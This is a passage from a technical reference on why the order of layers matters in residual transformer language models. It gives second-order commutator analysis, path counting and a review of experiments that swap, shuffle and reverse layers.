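where $f_j'(x)$ is the Jacobian of layer $j$ at $x$. The second term is the change that layer $i$ causes in layer $j$'s update. In the opposite order, layer $j$ changes layer $i$'s update instead, and the difference between the two orders is

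$$c_{ij}(x) = f_j'(x)\,f_i(x) - f_i'(x)\,f_j(x)$$

This is the nonlinear commutator. For linear layers it reduces to $(A_jA_i - A_iA_j)x$. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, prove the matching expansion for a stack of any depth:

$$x + \sum_i f_i(x) + \sum_{i<j} f_j'(x)\,f_i(x) + \cdots$$

If we write this out for the trained order and for a rearranged one, then subtract, we again get one commutator for each inverted pair. The same expression appears wherever two small steps can happen in either order. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) derives it for a model that takes one training step on each of two tasks, where it determines how much the final weights depend on the order of the tasks.

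Garcia uses the commutator to give three possible reasons why swapping neighboring layers often does little harm. Both layers may respond weakly to changes in their input. They may compute nearly the same function, in which case the two halves of the commutator cancel. Or they may compute different functions but affect each other in nearly equal ways, so that their order would hardly matter even though neither could replace the other.

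### How much worse reversal can be

The second-order formula limits how much worse reversal can perform than shuffling. This limit does not appear in the studies discussed so far. The derivation is original to this reference and uses only the expansion above.

Reversal inverts every pair, so its error $E_{\text{rev}}$ is the sum of all the commutators. A given pair is inverted in exactly half of all possible orders. Averaged over those orders, each commutator therefore counts half, and the mean error vector is $E_{\text{rev}}/2$. Individual shuffles scatter around this mean, and scatter can only increase the average squared length:

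$$\text{mean of } |E|^2 = \left|\tfrac{1}{2}E_{\text{rev}}\right|^2 + \text{scatter} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}|E_{\text{rev}}|^2$$

Second-order effects alone can make the error from reversal at most twice the root-mean-square error from random shuffling. If the loss grows with the square of the error, reversal can add at most four times as much loss as random shuffling does on average.

Each shuffle has a mirror image, which is the same order run backward. Any pair of layers is inverted in exactly one of the two, so their errors add up, to second order, to the error of reversal. An experimenter could check this by recording the residual stream at the end of the band for all three orders on the same text. Any mismatch would measure the terms that the approximation leaves out.

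Within the limit, the ratio depends on how the commutators combine. The table gives three cases for a band of 16 layers.

| How the commutators combine | Reversal's error divided by the root-mean-square shuffled error | The same for a squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, growing with the distance between the layers | 1.94 | 3.75 |
| Equal sizes, unrelated directions | about 1.4 | about 2 |
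| They cancel when all are added | 0 | 0 |

The first case arises if each layer's matrix equals the previous layer's matrix plus a fixed small matrix. The second case matches the earlier assumption that every inversion does equal harm.

The third case shows that reversal is not always worse than shuffling. Suppose a model has three layers, A, B and A, where the outer two are identical. Reversing them leaves the model unchanged. Four of the six possible orders put the two A layers next to each other, and these do cause error. With the matrices from the earlier example, the error has a length of 0.094 for A, A, B and 0.077 for B, A, A. A real model is unlikely to be this symmetrical, but partial cancellation would be enough to make reversal cause less error than shuffling. The theory is therefore compatible with the higher accuracy under reversal that Gong and colleagues found in TabPFN-3.

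The expansion also helps interpret the perplexities that Calvo González and colleagues measured in Llama 2 7B, which were 9.3 with eleven layers running in parallel and 9.1 with eleven layers shuffled. Running layers in parallel with their full updates removes every product term. Shuffling keeps half of them, on average, and replaces each of the others with the product in the opposite order. Suppose all these products have the same length $p$ and point in unrelated directions. With $N$ pairs, the squared error of parallel running is $Np^2$. Shuffling inverts half the pairs on average, and each inverted pair contributes $2p^2$ because it loses one product and gains a different one. The squared error of shuffling is therefore also $Np^2$.

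If a pair's two products had little in common, we would expect shuffling and reversal to nearly tie, as they did. Shuffling should have done clearly better if the layers came close to commuting. The comparison is only rough because the two bands of layers overlapped but were not identical.

Under the same assumptions, reversal would have a squared error of $2Np^2$ and would add twice as much loss as shuffling. A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity. The intact model had a perplexity of 6.2, so doubling the added loss would give the reversed model a perplexity of about 13, and quadrupling it, which is the limit, would give about 29. Reversing the same eleven layers would easily test these figures.

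Both numbers assume that loss rises with the square of the error. This is reasonable for small errors in a well-trained model, whose average loss should rise whichever way the output moves. Benchmark accuracy does not follow this rule, because a multiple-choice answer stays right until the error is large enough to put another option ahead. The factor of four therefore does not apply to the normalized scores that Sun and colleagues report.

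### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues pointed out that data can pass through each module of a residual network or go around it along the skip connection. A network with $n$ modules therefore contains $2^n$ paths from input to output, each using a different selection of modules. Deleting a module removes the half of the paths that use it. Their 54-module image classifier had $2^{54}$ paths. Deleting ten modules left $2^{44}$, about one in a thousand, but the error rate rose only to around 20%.

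Veit and colleagues used this picture to explain why their network could also tolerate reordering, which removes some paths and creates others that the network never used in training. The network had 110 layers, grouped into the 54 modules, and sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They had not randomly dropped modules during training to make it more robust. As they swapped more random pairs of modules, Kendall's tau fell and the error rose smoothly.

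This result fits the second-order formula, in which more swaps add more commutators, but the experiment covers only mild disorder. The standard 110-layer design has three stages of 18 modules, each with its own image size, and only modules with matching dimensions could be swapped. Pairs from different stages therefore kept their trained order. Even if the swaps had fully randomized the order within every stage, tau would have averaged about 0.7, compared with −1 for reversal.

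Counting the paths that survive a rearrangement seems to offer a way to compare shuffling with reversal. A path survives if its layers still run in their trained order. Paths that use one layer, or none, always survive. A path through $k$ layers survives a random shuffle with probability $1/k!$, since only one of the $k!$ orders of those layers is the trained one. The expected number of surviving paths is therefore

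$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{k!}$$

For 16 layers, the calculation gives these counts:

| Layers on the path | Trained order | Shuffled, on average | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 560 | 93 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,820 | 76 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 63,019 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 65,536 | 296 | 17 |

Shuffling preserves about 17 times as many paths as reversal. But counting paths overstates the damage from both, because it gives a path through ten layers the same weight as a path through one. Shuffling destroys more than 99% of the paths, so by the count alone, both should be disastrous.

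In a residual network, long paths usually matter much less. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the training signal came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. A more realistic count would therefore give each path a weight that shrinks with its length. If every layer on a path multiplies the weight by 0.1, shuffling 16 layers preserves 72% of the total weight and reversal preserves 57%. These percentages depend on the choice of 0.1, but they fit a gradual decline much better than the unweighted counts of 296 and 17 paths out of 65,536.

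Reordering the layers replaces each broken path with one that uses the same layers in a different order, and the error is the difference between the two. If the layers commute, there is no difference, so breaking 65,519 paths causes no error. Even a weighted count leaves this out, because it treats every broken path as a loss.

For nonlinear layers, the paths are only an approximation. A linear layer's output separates into contributions from different paths because its response to a sum is the sum of its responses to the parts, but a nonlinear layer responds to the whole stream at once. Dherin and Munn show that the second-order terms have the form $f_j'(x)f_i(x)$, in which the later layer enters only through its Jacobian at the original input, rather than the form $f_j(f_i(x))$ that the picture of data flowing along a path suggests. Higher-order terms involve second and higher derivatives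 and do not correspond to individual paths in any simple way.

### Large updates

The second-order formula depends on the later terms of the expansion being small. These terms can be large even when each update is small, because the number of terms grows quickly with the number of layers. Suppose each update is a tenth of the size of its input and all the updates reinforce each other. In a band of 16 layers, the single terms then add up to 1.6 times the size of the stream, the pairs to 1.2, the triples to 0.56 (nearly half as much as the pairs) and the groups of four to 0.18. In a band of three layers, the single terms add up to 0.3, the pairs to 0.03 and the triples to 0.001. The formula is therefore much more reliable for narrow bands than for the wide ones in which shuffling and reversal do most of their damage.

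Measurements of trained models suggest that the individual updates are not especially small either. Garcia estimated the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a small change in its input. Between the first and last layers, the average factor ranged from 0.75 to 1.8 in GPT-2 Medium and from about 1 to nearly 11 in Pythia-410M, where it was highest toward the end of the stack. Pythia's high factors might help explain why it tolerated reordering less well than Llama 2 in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, although Garcia did not measure these factors in Llama 2. The factors also apply only to changes in the direction that a layer magnifies most, and the updates of other layers may not point in that direction.

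Fernando and Guitchounts compared each layer's own Jacobian with the total Jacobian, which includes the skip connection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the layer's own Jacobian to the total, measured by size, fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. A layer that barely changed the residual stream would have a ratio near zero.

The most direct evidence comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, who measured interactions between neighboring layers without relying on an expansion. For two layers, they ran the later one with and without the earlier one's update in its input and recorded how much its own update changed:

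$$f_j(x + f_i(x)) - f_j(x)$$

In seven trained models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, the average change was 52% to 80% of the size of the later layer's update. For larger groups, the measurement subtracted everything that smaller groups could account for, leaving only the effect that required all the layers together. This remainder would shrink rapidly as the group grew if the expansion converged quickly. In Pythia-6.9B at the start of training, it did shrink, from 0.30 of the last layer's update for pairs to 0.02 for groups of six. After training, it was 0.54 for pairs and 1.40 for groups of six. Across all seven trained models, the remainders for groups of three to six ranged from 0.32 to 1.40.

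These interactions also affect the output. Kim and Lim tested this by subtracting either the interaction or a random vector of the same length from the residual stream. Subtracting the interaction did more damage in every model and at every group size. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the three-layer interaction multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector multiplied it by 2. The effect was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

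Trained layers therefore depend on combinations of earlier layers in ways that a sum over pairs does not capture, so the factor of two is more useful as a test than as a firm prediction for real models. If reversal added more than four times as much loss as the average shuffle, interactions among three or more layers would be one likely cause. The middle of the stack may follow the second-order formula more closely than Kim and Lim's averages suggest, because they averaged over the whole depth, and in Pythia-410M the strongest interactions were concentrated fairly early. They also measured layers only in their trained order. A commutator is the difference between two interactions, so it can be small even when both are large.

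### Normalization and unfamiliar inputs

Transformers also normalize the stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward part uses it, so a layer responds mainly to the stream's direction. This often reduces the error from reordering, because when the stream is long compared with an update, adding the update barely changes that direction, and later layers receive almost the same normalized input as before.

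A large update that arrives early has the opposite effect. Suppose the stream has length 1 when it enters the band, and a layer that normally runs late adds an update of length 2 at right angles to it. The stream now has length $\sqrt{5}$, so after normalization the original contents reach the next layer at only 45% of their former strength. This affects every later layer in the band, including those that don't use the new update. The rescaling depends on the combined length of everything in the stream, so it cannot be divided exactly into contributions from pairs of layers. The rescaling may matter in practice because later layers tend to make larger updates, and reversal runs them first.

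Another problem is that the expansion evaluates every layer at $x$, the input to the whole band, which only the first layer received in training. The last of 16 layers always ran after 15 other updates, but under reversal it runs first and receives $x$. The formula relies on the layer's behavior at $x$ following smoothly from its behavior on familiar inputs. Training did not enforce this, since the layer never had to produce a useful update at $x$. Attention can make the layer's behavior change abruptly, because a moderate shift in attention scores can move most of the weight from one token to another.

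A layer might work well without a distant layer's update but fail without its neighbor's, or the reverse. The second-order formula is consistent with either, because it doesn't constrain how the commutators change with the distance between two layers.

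## Order between neighbours and order over long distances

Reversing the middle layers puts each layer before the one it used to follow, and puts late-middle layers before early-middle ones. Either change could account for the damage. It may be that a layer must run after its immediate predecessor (local order), or that the early-middle layers must run before the late-middle ones, even if neighbors swap places (long-range order).

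Sun and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these claims. Reversal inverts more neighbouring pairs and more distant pairs than a typical shuffle, so it should do more damage under either claim. Experiments that move layers by a known distance provide better evidence.

### Swapping two neighbors

The smallest rearrangement is a swap of two neighboring layers. Sun and colleagues did this to the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, and the model kept working. Lad and colleagues ran the same test on 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model a million tokens of text and compared its predictions before and after the change. The 2025 NeurIPS version of their paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reports that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy.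 That range covers deleted layers as well as swapped ones, but it can't include the first layer, where both changes were catastrophic.

In the middle of the stack, swapping two adjacent layers did less damage than deleting the first of them. For example, if the swapped model ran layers 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the model with a deletion ran 1, 2, 4, 5. Layer 4 received the same input in both, so the difference in damage came from running layer 3 late instead of leaving it out. Layer 3's update was evidently still useful after layer 4, which normally builds on it, had already run.

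Local order may still matter, because reversing 16 layers inverts 15 neighbouring pairs at once, and small effects add up. If swapping one pair changed 5% of a model's predictions, swapping eight separate pairs would change about a third of them, assuming the effects were independent.

Lad and colleagues also examined what the swapped layers added to the residual stream in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They compared the output of each attention part and each MLP with its output in the intact model and with the output of the layer it had replaced. In general, a layer that had moved one place still produced an output in much the same direction as before. The exceptions were the MLPs in the first half of the middle layers, whose outputs resembled those of the displaced layer even more than their own former outputs. The MLP at a given depth therefore produced roughly the output normal for that depth,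 whichever layer it came from.

Around the midpoint of both models, this resemblance dropped sharply, and the outputs of the later MLPs were nearly at right angles to those of their neighbours. A swap can therefore do little harm early on because the two layers do similar work, and later because they do separate work that depends little on which runs first. The attention sublayers in the second half of Pythia were more sensitive to their position than those in GPT-2, which may be one reason why reordering harmed Pythia more than Llama 2.

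These similarities are compatible with Kim and Lim's finding that removing one layer's update changes the next layer's update by 52% to 80% of its size, because an update can keep its general direction and still lose a good deal of detail. If the length of the update stays the same, a change of 52% leaves a cosine similarity of 0.86, and a change of 80% leaves 0.68.

### Exchanging layers at different distances

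Garcia exchanged layers that were up to four places apart and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Let $p(\cdot\mid x)$ be the probabilities that the intact model gives to each possible next token after a text $x$, and let $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}(\cdot\mid x)$ be the probabilities after layers $i$ and $j$ have traded places. The interchange distance between the two layers is

$$d(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

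Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over a set of texts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. At a score of 0.10, the rearranged model assigns roughly 10% less probability to the tokens that the intact model predicted. Garcia's replacement test, which overwrites one layer with a copy of the other, uses the same kind of score, but a high score there shows that one layer can't perform the other's function, whatever the order.

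Swapping neighbouring layers again did little damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 31 neighbouring pairs had interchange scores below 0.10, and the best pair, layers 25 and 26, scored 0.001. These pairs include the first two layers, although disturbing the first layer was catastrophic in every model that Lad and colleagues tested, so that pair's score should be rechecked.

Swapping layers disrupted Qwen3-8B more. Its best pair, also layers 25 and 26, scored 0.056. Garcia tested all 102 pairs of layers at most three places apart and found 18 with scores below 0.10. He also counts 18 among the 35 neighboring pairs alone, which implies that none of the 67 more distant pairs scored that low. However, he places all 18 between layers 15 and 30, where only 15 neighboring pairs fit, so the figures are not entirely consistent. Even if a few of the 18 were more distant pairs, most would probably still be neighbors.

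In his other comparisons by distance, Garcia divides the interchange score by the replacement score for the same two layers. He gives these ratios for Qwen3-8B and for two 16-layer, 152-million-parameter models that he trained. The two small models differ only in how they represent token positions. One uses the "rotary" method, as most recent language models do, and the other uses the older "absolute" method. The paper contains two sets of averages for Qwen3-8B, and the table shows both.

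| Places apart | Inversions | Qwen3-8B (mean) | Small rotary model (median) | Small absolute model (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 or 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.79 or 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.96 or 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 7 | not tested | 1.44 | 1.36 |

Swapping two neighbouring layers changed the predictions about a third to a half as much as overwriting one with a copy of the other. When the layers were three places apart, swapping changed the predictions about as much as overwriting, or more. The interchange score must therefore rise with distance, unless overwriting a layer does less harm when the copy comes from further away, which seems unlikely.

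A longer exchange also inverts more pairs, so this rise doesn't show that long-range order matters more than local order. Exchanging layers 10 and 13 inverts five pairs, of which two are neighbours, two are two places apart, and one is three places apart. If overwriting did the same harm at every distance in Qwen3-8B, an exchange over three places would do about 2 to 2.6 times the harm of an exchange between neighbours but invert five times as many pairs, so the harm per inversion would fall with distance. If overwriting does more harm at longer distances, the harm per inversion would fall less, or might rise. Four places is also a short distance in a band of 16 layers, whose ends are 15 places apart.

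Garcia also followed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, from their random starting weights to the end of training. For neighboring layers, he subtracted the interchange score from the replacement score. The average difference grew from 0.035 to 0.263 in the smaller model and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the larger one. After training, replacing a layer with its neighbor was therefore much more harmful than swapping the two. We can't tell from the difference alone whether swapping them became more or less harmful during training.

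Results from some of Garcia's small models suggest that interchange became more harmful during training. In two 24-layer models, the average ratio of interchange to replacement rose between 5,000 and 30,000 training steps, from 0.38 to 0.82 in one and from 0.46 to 0.68 in the other. The ratio and the difference between the two scores can grow together. If the interchange score rose from 0.02 to 0.40 while the replacement score rose from 0.05 to 0.60, the difference would grow from 0.03 to 0.20 and the ratio from 0.40 to 0.67. Kim and Lim found that interactions between neighboring layers in Pythia-6.9B became stronger during training, which also makes an increase in harm from interchange plausible. Plotting the interchange score alone throughout training would show whether it occurred.

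### Swapping blocks of layers

Swapping whole blocks moves layers much further while keeping most neighbours together. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) swapped adjacent blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers in 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. With blocks of four, layers 8 to 15 run in the order 12, 13, 14, 15, 8, 9, 10, 11.

Swapping two adjacent blocks of $k$ layers inverts $k^2$ pairs, because every layer in one block changes order with every layer in the other. Each of the $2k$ layers moves $k$ places. For any $k$, three junctions change: where the stream enters the swapped region, where it passes between the two blocks, and where it leaves.

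| Layers in each block | Inversions | Total displacement | Junctions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 3 |
| 8 | 64 | 128 | 3 |

The researchers scored the models on LAMBADA and on a synthetic test in which the model reads a list of assignments, such as a=1 and e=9, and must then give the value of one variable. Guessing gets 20% on the synthetic test. In the conventionally trained model, swapping single layers did little harm except near the input. Accuracy fell quickly as the swapped blocks grew longer, and it reached chance when two eight-layer blocks in the middle of the model were swapped.

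In each of those two blocks, every layer except the first still ran directly after the layer that preceded it in training. Preserving local order almost everywhere was therefore not enough to keep the model working.

Long-range order is the obvious explanation, but swapping longer blocks also makes the jumps at the three changed junctions larger. If layers 4 to 11 are swapped with layers 12 to 19, layer 3 feeds layer 12, a jump of nine places. When single layers are swapped, the corresponding jump is only two places. Skipping layers 4 to 11 would create the same jump from layer 3 to layer 12 without inverting any pair. If the swapped model did worse than the model with those layers skipped, the wrong order would be causing harm in addition to any caused by the jump.

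Shuffling the same 16 layers would be another useful comparison. The swap inverts 64 of their 120 pairs and a random order inverts 60 on average, so the two have nearly the same Kendall's tau. But the swap inverts only one neighboring pair, compared with seven or eight in a typical shuffle, and its inverted pairs are farther apart in the trained order, 8 places on average instead of 5.7. If the shuffled model stayed above chance, tau would not capture some important difference between the two orders, and the distance between the inverted layers would be a good candidate for that difference.

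### Models grown in depth

Kapl and colleagues ran the same swaps on models that had gained their layers gradually. Each model began training with four layers. At five later points, four layers from the middle were copied and the copies inserted there, bringing the total to 24. One method, MIDAS, copies an existing block of four. The researchers' own variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact center. Both methods needed about 77% as much computation as conventional training.

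Swapping blocks of up to four layers reduced the grown models' accuracy relatively little. The models stayed above chance even after swaps of eight-layer blocks from the middle.

The grown models most likely tolerate reordering because their blocks began as copies. Swapping two identical blocks would change nothing, and the grown models' blocks still had similar feed-forward weights at the end of training, while those in the conventional model had almost no similarity. Idle layers don't explain the tolerance, because when the researchers read off an answer after each layer, the grown models kept improving up to the last layer, whereas the conventional model had reached its final accuracy on variable assignment by layer 18. The way a model gains its layers in training can therefore weaken long-range order considerably, so that order is not a fixed consequence of stacking layers on a residual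 stream.

The grown models were instead sensitive to local order. Kapl and colleagues reversed four consecutive layers at a time, at different depths, which inverts only six pairs of layers. In the grown models, this did far more damage than swapping two blocks of two layers, which inverts four pairs, or even two blocks of four, which inverts 16. Inversions therefore can't all be equally harmful. Sun and colleagues explained shuffling's advantage by saying that reversal agrees least with the trained order, but that explanation would predict more damage from the 16 inversions than from the six.

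The four-layer blocks can change places with each other as long as the layers inside them stay in order. Kapl and colleagues conclude from the block swaps that the internal order of a block matters less than its presence as a unit, but the swaps can't fully support this because they leave the order inside each block unchanged. The reversals do change that order, and they show that it matters a great deal.

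Reversals did the most damage when they crossed a boundary between blocks, covering the last two layers of one block and the first two of the next. The researchers found that the layers within a block have distinct roles. The third layer of each middle block draws directly on almost all the layers before it, and skipping the second layer often disturbs the third more than any other. But this dependence doesn't explain the damage at the boundaries, because those reversals leave each block's second layer ahead of its third. For example, if one block is layers 4 to 7 and the next is layers 8 to 11, reversing layers 6 to 9 gives the order 4, 5, 9, 8, 7, 6, 10, 11. The second block now starts before the first has finished. The last layer of each block makes the block's largest attention contribution relative to the stream, so the next block may depend on receiving it. Moving only that layer would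 test this.

The conventional model showed nearly the opposite pattern. It was fairly robust to four-layer reversals among its later layers but not to swaps of large blocks. The researchers found the same greater tolerance of block swaps and sensitivity at block boundaries in grown models with 32 layers and 360 million parameters. Meta trained Llama 2 at its full depth from the start, so the conventional model is the better guide to how Llama 2 might respond.

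### A test that would separate the two claims

The block swaps suggest a way to divide full reversal into a local part and a mostly long-range part. Take a band of 16 layers and split it into four blocks of four. Reversing the layers inside each block, while leaving the blocks in place, gives

4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5, 12, 11, 10, 9, 16, 15, 14, 13.

Reversing the order of the blocks, while leaving the layers inside each block in order, gives

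13, 14, 15, 16, 9, 10, 11, 12, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Doing both produces full reversal. The table gives counts for the kinds of disorder that would be harmful under each claim. The "early and late" row covers pairs with one layer from the first eight and one from the last eight.

| Measure, 16 layers | Reversed inside blocks | Block order reversed | Fully reversed | Shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
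| Inversions, out of 120 | 24 | 96 | 120 | 60 |
| Total displacement | 32 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| Neighboring pairs inverted, out of 15 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Neighboring pairs no longer consecutive in trained order, out of 15 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 14.1 |
| Early and late pairs inverted, out of 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 32 |

If only local order matters, reversing the layers inside each block should do nearly as much damage as full reversal, and reversing the order of the blocks should do little. If only long-range order matters, we should see the opposite.

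If performance depends mainly on the order of neighboring layers, a model with its block order reversed should do better than the average shuffled model, since it inverts 3 neighboring pairs instead of 7.5. If performance depends mainly on long-range order, the reversed model should do worse, since it inverts all 64 pairs of an early and a late layer instead of about 32. Because these predictions are opposite, comparing the two models can distinguish between the claims without an exact estimate of the damage.

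A stricter version of local order requires each layer to run directly after its trained predecessor. Full reversal breaks all 15 of these connections, and a random order breaks 14.1 on average. The strict version therefore predicts almost no difference between shuffling and reversal, so it can't by itself explain why Llama 2 and BERT did better when shuffled than when reversed.

A third possibility is that distance is irrelevant and every inversion does the same harm. Reversing the block order would then do four times as much damage as reversing inside the blocks, because it inverts four times as many pairs. Greater damage from reversing the block order would therefore support the importance of long-range order only if it were clearly more than four times as large, on a measure of damage proportional to the number of inversions.

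Blocks of eight largely remove this difficulty. Reversing the layers inside two eight-layer blocks inverts 56 pairs, and swapping the blocks inverts 64, so the two arrangements would do almost equal harm if every inversion did the same harm. But reversing inside the blocks inverts 14 of the 15 neighboring pairs and none of the 64 pairs with one layer in each block, while swapping the blocks inverts all 64 of those pairs, only one of which is a neighboring pair. The two arrangements still differ in total displacement, which is 64 for reversing and 128 for swapping.

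Reversing the order of the four blocks could do more damage than reversing the layers inside each block because of the larger jumps at the edges of the band, rather than the order inside it. The layer before the band feeds layer 13 when the block order is reversed, a jump of 13 places, but feeds layer 4 when the layers are reversed only inside the blocks. Comparing block-order reversal with full reversal avoids most of this problem, since full reversal has similar jumps of 16 places and the same total displacement. Full reversal also inverts the 24 pairs of layers inside the blocks, so any extra damage would suggest that local order matters even after long-range order is lost.

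The second-order formula for the error makes a further prediction. Running the arrangement reversed inside its blocks backward gives the one with its block order reversed. As with any such mirror pair, their errors should add up to the error of full reversal:

$$E_{\text{full}} \approx E_{\text{inside}} + E_{\text{blocks}}$$

The size and direction of the two errors on the right, measured in the stream at the end of the band, would show how much each part contributes to full reversal. If their sum were far from the error on the left, interactions among three or more layers would be too strong for the division to mean much.

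None of the studies discussed so far ran all three arrangements on the same layers. Sun and colleagues ran full reversal, and Kapl and colleagues reversed single groups of four layers and swapped pairs of blocks. Their swap of two eight-layer blocks is half of the eight-layer comparison, and it reduced the conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance to chance. The other half would be to reverse each of those blocks in place. The conventional model tolerated four-layer reversals among its later layers, which suggests that it might do better than chance on this test. But reversing eight layers changes the order of 28 pairs of layers instead of six, and both blocks would be reversed at once.

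## What could give depth a direction

If experiments like these confirmed that late-middle layers have to run after early-middle ones, we would know that depth has a direction, but not why. The layers may carry out broad stages of processing, or some may depend on results that others have computed. Later layers may make larger updates, which do harm when applied early. Or most layers may make similar small corrections, in which case the order should matter only a little. Several of these accounts could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about when reversal should do more damage than shuffling.

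### Stages of processing

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Where | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a long word | Attention goes mainly to the nearest preceding tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Work out what words mean in context | A simple classifier identifies a word's sense most accurately from the stream near the midpoint |
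| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn meanings into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

They also used the logit lens, which converts the stream after an intermediate layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In the first half of the model these predictions were very uncertain, although the classifiers could already extract much about word meaning from the stream. Uncertainty began to fall steadily around the midpoint.

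Experiments on the middle layers mostly leave the first and last stages alone, so they would mainly mix layers from the feature engineering and prediction ensembling stages. Reversal runs the layers that turn features into predictions before most of the features exist, and the missing features are then computed too late for those layers to use.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a change at the same depth in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Through much of the first half, the layers' updates tended to point against the existing contents of the stream, partly erasing them. From the middle onward, the updates tended to reinforce those contents. The researchers then skipped a layer for only the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few special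 layers at the very top. The first half therefore prepares information that other tokens use, while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

This is better evidence for a direction than most of the measurements in the table, because it comes from intervening in the model. A classifier that works best at the midpoint shows what the stream contains when the layers run in their trained order, but not whether the later layers need that information or whether the earlier layers could have produced it in another order. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in several.

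Not all models divide in the same way, either. Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers of Qwen 3 32B hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. The model seemed to start combining information across tokens only around layer 40.

If stages give depth its direction, order should matter little within a stage. Reversing a band of layers inside one stage should do about as much damage as shuffling it, and reversal should do more damage than shuffling once the band crosses a boundary between stages. The experiments on Llama 2 7B can't show this, because all but the narrowest bands probably contained layers from both sides of the midpoint.

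### Dependence on earlier results

A layer may also need a specific input from another layer, not just a finished stage. Sun and colleagues give the example of a painter who paints wheels only after seeing the body of a car. Such a layer would add little to the residual stream until it received that input.

One test of the idea used the looped version of parallel running, which feeds the averaged result back through the same layers. No layer receives another's update in the first round, but in the second, every layer can respond to what all the others added. Three rounds are therefore enough to complete a chain of three dependent steps, whichever layers perform them.

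Three rounds did much better than one and also beat shuffling. With BERT, the looped version sometimes scored higher than the intact model. In tests of 1 to 28 rounds on Llama 2 7B, the best number of rounds was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers until those layers made up nearly the whole model.

Averaging over $M$ layers may account for that proportionality, because $K$ rounds add about $K/M$ of the usual total, which reaches its normal size when $K$ equals $M$. But this doesn't explain why three rounds did so well. With 15 layers, three rounds add only about a fifth of the usual total, whereas shuffling adds every update in full. The layers may have benefited from one another's results, or small updates computed from unfamiliar inputs may do less harm than large ones.

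Calvo González and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by adding the parallel updates in full. Perplexity still rose considerably, so the layers of Llama 2 7B use one another's updates. But dependence alone doesn't give depth a direction, because neither order is better if two layers depend equally on each other's updates.

A looped model serves both directions equally. For linear layers with small updates, multiplying out $K = M$ rounds gives

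$$\Big(I+\frac{1}{M}\sum_i A_i\Big)^M = I + \sum_i A_i + \frac{M-1}{2M}\sum_{i,j}A_jA_i + \cdots$$

With 16 layers, the factor in front of the products is 0.47, so each layer's response to each other layer is present at nearly half strength, in both orders. Averaging over all possible shuffles gives almost the same result, since each pair runs in each order half the time. To this approximation, looping produces the average shuffle without the variation between individual shuffles, and it should do slightly better than a typical one. Sun and colleagues found the same ranking, though they used three rounds rather than $M$.

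To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time while Llama 3.1 70B processed math problems from GSM8K. If $u_l$ is the normal update of a later layer $l$ and $\bar u_l$ is its update after the skip, the effect on that layer is

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

They took the largest value over all tokens and ten problems, to catch dependencies that the model uses only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the updates from later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected the final prediction about as strongly. The later layers seem to do important work while depending little on one another.

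A second version of the test removed a layer's direct contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. It showed scattered pairs of strongly linked layers, some of them not close together. Such links could make long-range order matter even if most pairs of layers were almost independent.

If Sun and colleagues are right that reasoning tasks involve step-by-step computation within a single pass, harder problems should make more use of the deeper layers, which can build on more earlier results. Csordás and colleagues tested this on competition math problems of increasing difficulty and on questions that require several facts in a row, using 20 examples per level. The average depth of the influential layers stayed about the same. Layers can therefore depend on one another without each performing one step of the problem, which makes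 the step-by-step explanation less convincing.

Neighboring layers may also depend on each other through corrections. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's updates in five of seven major model families. The strength of the correction depended on what the preceding layer had just added. A correcting layer that runs too early would have nothing to correct, so the update it normally reduces would stay in the stream at full strength.

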